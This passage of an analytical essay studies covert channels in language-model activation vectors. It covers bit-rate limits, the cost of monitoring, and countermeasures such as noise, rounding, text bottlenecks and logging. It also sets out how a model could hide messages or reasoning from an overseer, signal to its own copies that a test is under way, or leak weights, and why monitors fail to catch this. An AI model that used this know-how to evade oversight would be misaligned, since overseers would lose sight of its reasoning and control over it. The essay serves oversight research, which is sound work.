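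Quiet directions also offer no advantage against a warden who knows how strong the content should be in each direction. In the 1,550-bit example, the hidden signal doubles the power in 3,096 directions, which raises the total power in those directions by about 40 standard deviations in a single vector.

### When the law fails

The law doesn't depend entirely on the noise following a bell curve. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) derives limits on the hidden payload for general additive noise. But the law can fail, and according to *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026), the number of hidden bits may grow in proportion to n if the warden is unsure of the channel's statistics without a message, a helper adds random interference, or the sender knows the channel's current state.

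A sender can't always rely on the warden's uncertainty about the noise level. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) criticizes earlier work for assuming that the actual noise was at the worst possible level for the warden. At other noise levels, the warden may detect a message that the analysis treated as safe.

These theorems are about radio-like channels, but their conditions suggest why the law may not protect the overseer of a language model. The overseer needs to know what the vectors would look like without a hidden message. Recomputing the vectors from the text and the weights reveals changes that someone made after the model produced them. But if the model learned to add the message, recomputing the vectors reproduces the message too.

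An older version of the model could serve as a baseline, but training also changes activations for many reasons unrelated to hidden messages. Training may also have made the hidden signal part of the model's normal behaviour. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the length of hidden messages may grow in proportion to n if the sender can shape the behaviour that the warden treats as normal. The square-root law therefore gives little reassurance about a model that has always sent hidden messages.

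### A few bits can be enough

Capacity is a poor measure of danger when the message is short. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a noiseless channel that takes 1 unit of time to send the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, doubling with each bit. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it delivers any four-bit message without error in 15 units. They propose a "small message criterion", under which designers specify the length, speed and accuracy of the leaked messages they will tolerate.

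*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small fixed leak would compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak would. Language models face both risks. Telling another copy of the model that a test is under way takes 1 bit, and choosing among a thousand prearranged plans takes 10. At 29 bits per vector, a 128-bit encryption key would take five vectors. Sending all the weights of a model with 8 billion of them, at 16 bits each, would take over 4 billion vectors at that rate, but only about 2 million at the ceiling set by the number format. High capacity therefore matters much more for stealing weights than for coordinating a plan.

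Small messages can also be reliable. Suppose the sender adds a fixed pattern for "yes" and its negative for "no", and the receiver checks which one fits better. If the pattern has 1% of the power of the ordinary content, its strength is 6.4 times the noise along its direction. In the Gaussian example, the receiver would then make fewer than one error in a billion vectors. With 0.1% of the power, it would be wrong about 2% of the time, but repeating the message across four vectors would reduce that to about 3 in 100,000.

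A single written token has room for a message of this size, so a model doesn't need activation vectors to send it. The size of the vectors matters more for how hard they are to check. Suppose an overseer tested every vector against 12 million feature directions, the number that were active in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. At a width of 4,096, this would take about 49 billion multiplications per vector. A forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B takes roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so the checks would require about six times as much computation as running the model. Even if each check had only a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, there would be about 12 false alarms per vector. The hidden pattern might also lie along a direction that isn't on the list.

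Checking text for hidden messages is also hard, because a sender can phrase the same thing in many ways. But an overseer has far fewer bits to examine in text, and people can judge whether the visible message makes sense.

### What hidden communication requires

A model also needs a reason to hide something, which training could supply by rewarding an outcome while penalizing the visible reasoning or messages that lead to it. The evidence for this comes from text. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that models learn to hide a given message in text far more readily than they learn to reason inside innocent-looking text, although they can learn to reason this way when the visible task makes it easy. *NEST* (2026) finds that frontier models struggled to reason and hide the reasoning at the same time, and attributes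 this to the combined workload rather than a lack of channel capacity.

These limits may not apply to vectors, because a hidden state doesn't have to read as fluent prose and a model already does much of its computation in hidden states. But ordinary next-token training doesn't specifically reward hiding information from an overseer. Pressure to do so would have to come from later training, such as reinforcement learning with a monitor that reads vectors.

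The sender and receiver also need a shared code. Copies of the same model have the same weights, so one copy may be able to read whatever another has learned to write. Interlat showed that a model can also be trained to read vectors from another company's model. A code for a few bits can be as simple as one agreed direction. A shared cramming code failed on new texts, which suggests that rich messages are harder to send. An overseer with the weights also has the code in principle, but has to find it among everything else the model computes.

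The receiver must then act on the message, and the evidence that models do this is mixed even when communication is open. Interlat's receivers used the content of the vectors they received, but the chess model ignored the content of its thoughts, and LatentMAS often gained nothing from the transfer between agents. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) found that a deliberately planted vector could influence bidding agents in a simulated auction. However, the effect was much weaker in one of four model families, and the researchers had told the receivers to expect a private message. The study shows that this kind of channel can work, but not that models would start using it by themselves.

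Finally, the message has to survive rounding and the processing in later layers. A vector crammed with thousands of bits is fragile because it leaves little margin for error. A one-bit signal spread across thousands of entries is much more robust, as the error rates above indicate, and it is also harder to find.

There is some evidence that each of these requirements can be met, but it comes from different systems, and mostly from experiments in which researchers deliberately set up the communication. None of the experiments discussed here shows a model meeting all the requirements without that setup.

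### Measures that narrow the channel

Lampson's preferred remedy was to have a program's caller choose everything the program puts into its output channels. He recognized that enforcing this could take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the channels' capacity as a less demanding alternative, if the customer could accept a small leak. Both ideas apply to vectors. The table compares five measures, using the 29-bit signal at a width of 4,096 where a calculation is possible.

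| Measure | Effect on hidden messages | Known cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise with 55% of the content's power | Limit falls from 29 to 19 bits per vector | GPT-2 small stayed close to its original predictions after fine-tuning |
| Round entries to 4 bits | Limit stays near 29 bits | Some loss of accuracy, which careful methods reduce |
| Pass on only a written token | At most about 17 bits per step by this route | GPT-2 did better at arithmetic, but teams of agents ran about four times slower |
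| Train thoughts to be decodable | No guaranteed limit | GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy rose from 31.2% to 34.9% |
| Log every vector | No limit, but allows later checks | About 8 kilobytes per vector |

The noise level in the first row corresponds to the 0.75 bits per entry in Murphy's experiment. Such noise does little to a message hidden under ordinary content, because the content already interferes with the message more than the noise does. It matters much more against the most dangerous receivers, which know the content and can subtract it. With noise at 1% of the content's power, such a receiver could get up to 2,048 bits from the hidden signal. At 55%, it could get about 54 bits, which is still enough for a short message.

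Coarse rounding fails to remove the signal for a related reason. Suppose the entries follow a bell curve and a 4-bit quantizer covers four standard deviations on each side of the mean. Its steps are about 0.53 standard deviations wide, while the 1% signal changes each entry by about 0.1. A single entry will usually round to the same value with or without the signal, but the signal pushes some of the 4,096 entries across a boundary, and the receiver can average over all of them. The rounding adds noise with only about 2% of the content's power. Coarser rounding reduces the room for large messages much more than for faint ones.

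A written token puts a firm limit on how much information it can carry, regardless of what the model has learned. The limit applies only if nothing else is passed on. Sharing the key-value cache between agents would reopen a much wider channel, and a single model can still read its own cache at later positions. Whether written tokens hurt performance also depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, written steps did better on arithmetic and continuous thoughts did better on ProntoQA. Narrower vectors are a possible compromise, and the design in *GRIP* limits each reasoning step to a few bits.

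Training thoughts to be decodable could help overseers without making a model less accurate. Chen and colleagues' reconstruction decoder produced the gain in the table, but they acknowledge that the method is hard to scale because it needs worked solutions, and that they tested it mainly on GPT-2. When they gave the model a continuous thought for every token of the written solution, its accuracy approached that of written reasoning but didn't exceed it.

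Decodability also doesn't rule out a second message. A GPT-2 vector takes up 12,288 bits at 16 bits per entry, while a written step of a dozen tokens contains at most about 190. Training a decoder to recover the step doesn't penalize anything else in the vector. An operator could guard against this by decoding the vector into text, building a new vector from the text alone, and passing on only the new vector. This resembles Lampson's remedy, since anything the text left out would be lost. That could include information the model needs. The natural language autoencoders described earlier lose 20–40% of the variance in this kind of round trip.

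Logging activation vectors lets overseers examine them after an incident. One vector per token from Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 2,000 times as much space as the text. For a billion tokens, that is about 8 terabytes, or 131 terabytes for the whole key-value cache. An operator with the model's weights may be able to save only the inputs and recompute the vectors later, as long as it reproduces the arithmetic exactly, but it has to store vectors from another company's model. Kaur and colleagues propose linking each recorded vector to the receiver's next action, so that an overseer can test whether the vector influenced it.

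### Should models keep reasoning in text?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives overseers a valuable but fragile way to notice bad intentions. It asks developers to take this into account when choosing architectures and training methods, because a model that reasons in vectors may not need to write its thoughts down. More recently, Redwood Research described the extra opaque depth in one open model as somewhat concerning, and Kaur and colleagues called private vectors between agents a governance problem, because an audit of the transcript could miss the most informative channel.

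The case for text doesn't depend on a model being completely honest in its written reasoning. Schulz and colleagues explain that if a task needs more steps than a model can carry out internally, their absence from its text is evidence that it isn't doing the task. This argument fails if the model can hide the steps in other text, so it matters that Schulz and colleagues found such hiding hard to learn. The argument also fails if the model can carry out the steps in vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure, opaque serial depth, that shows how far an architecture weakens the argument.

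Some people doubt that reasoning in vectors will replace reasoning in text, partly because it is harder to train. A model trained on text can process every position in a document at once because it already has all the tokens. If each position needs a vector from the top layer of the previous one, the model has to compute the positions in order. Errors must also travel back through long chains of vectors during training, which can make it unstable. A company could avoid much of this by adding vectors only during reinforcement learning, but the standard methods there adjust token probabilities.

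Text also has advantages that don't show up in a comparison of bandwidth. Sampling tokens at random lets a model make many different attempts at a problem, and a developer can then select the best. A chain of vectors with no randomness produces the same attempt every time. When one token can't carry enough information, the model can also write more, and later positions can still read its earlier vectors through attention. The gains from vector communication have been small so far, which supports these doubts, though most of the experiments used small models and short training runs.

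Others question whether vector reasoning would be unreadable. Chen and colleagues call decodability "a functional prerequisite for performance", though, as noted earlier, their own results don't fully fit this claim. They hope that training for decodability will keep latent reasoning open to audits. The solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found in continuous thoughts may have been readable only because of how the models were trained. Neither study shows that thoughts would stay readable in a large model trained mainly on rewards.

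The limit on how much information a written token can carry holds after any amount of further training, provided that no other channel for hidden information opens. But evidence that a model's vectors are readable applies only to the version that researchers tested, so they would have to check again after each training run. Restricting a model to written reasoning sacrifices little performance as long as text works about as well as vectors. If vectors became much better, a company that stayed with text would fall behind competitors that used vectors, and would have a strong incentive to switch.
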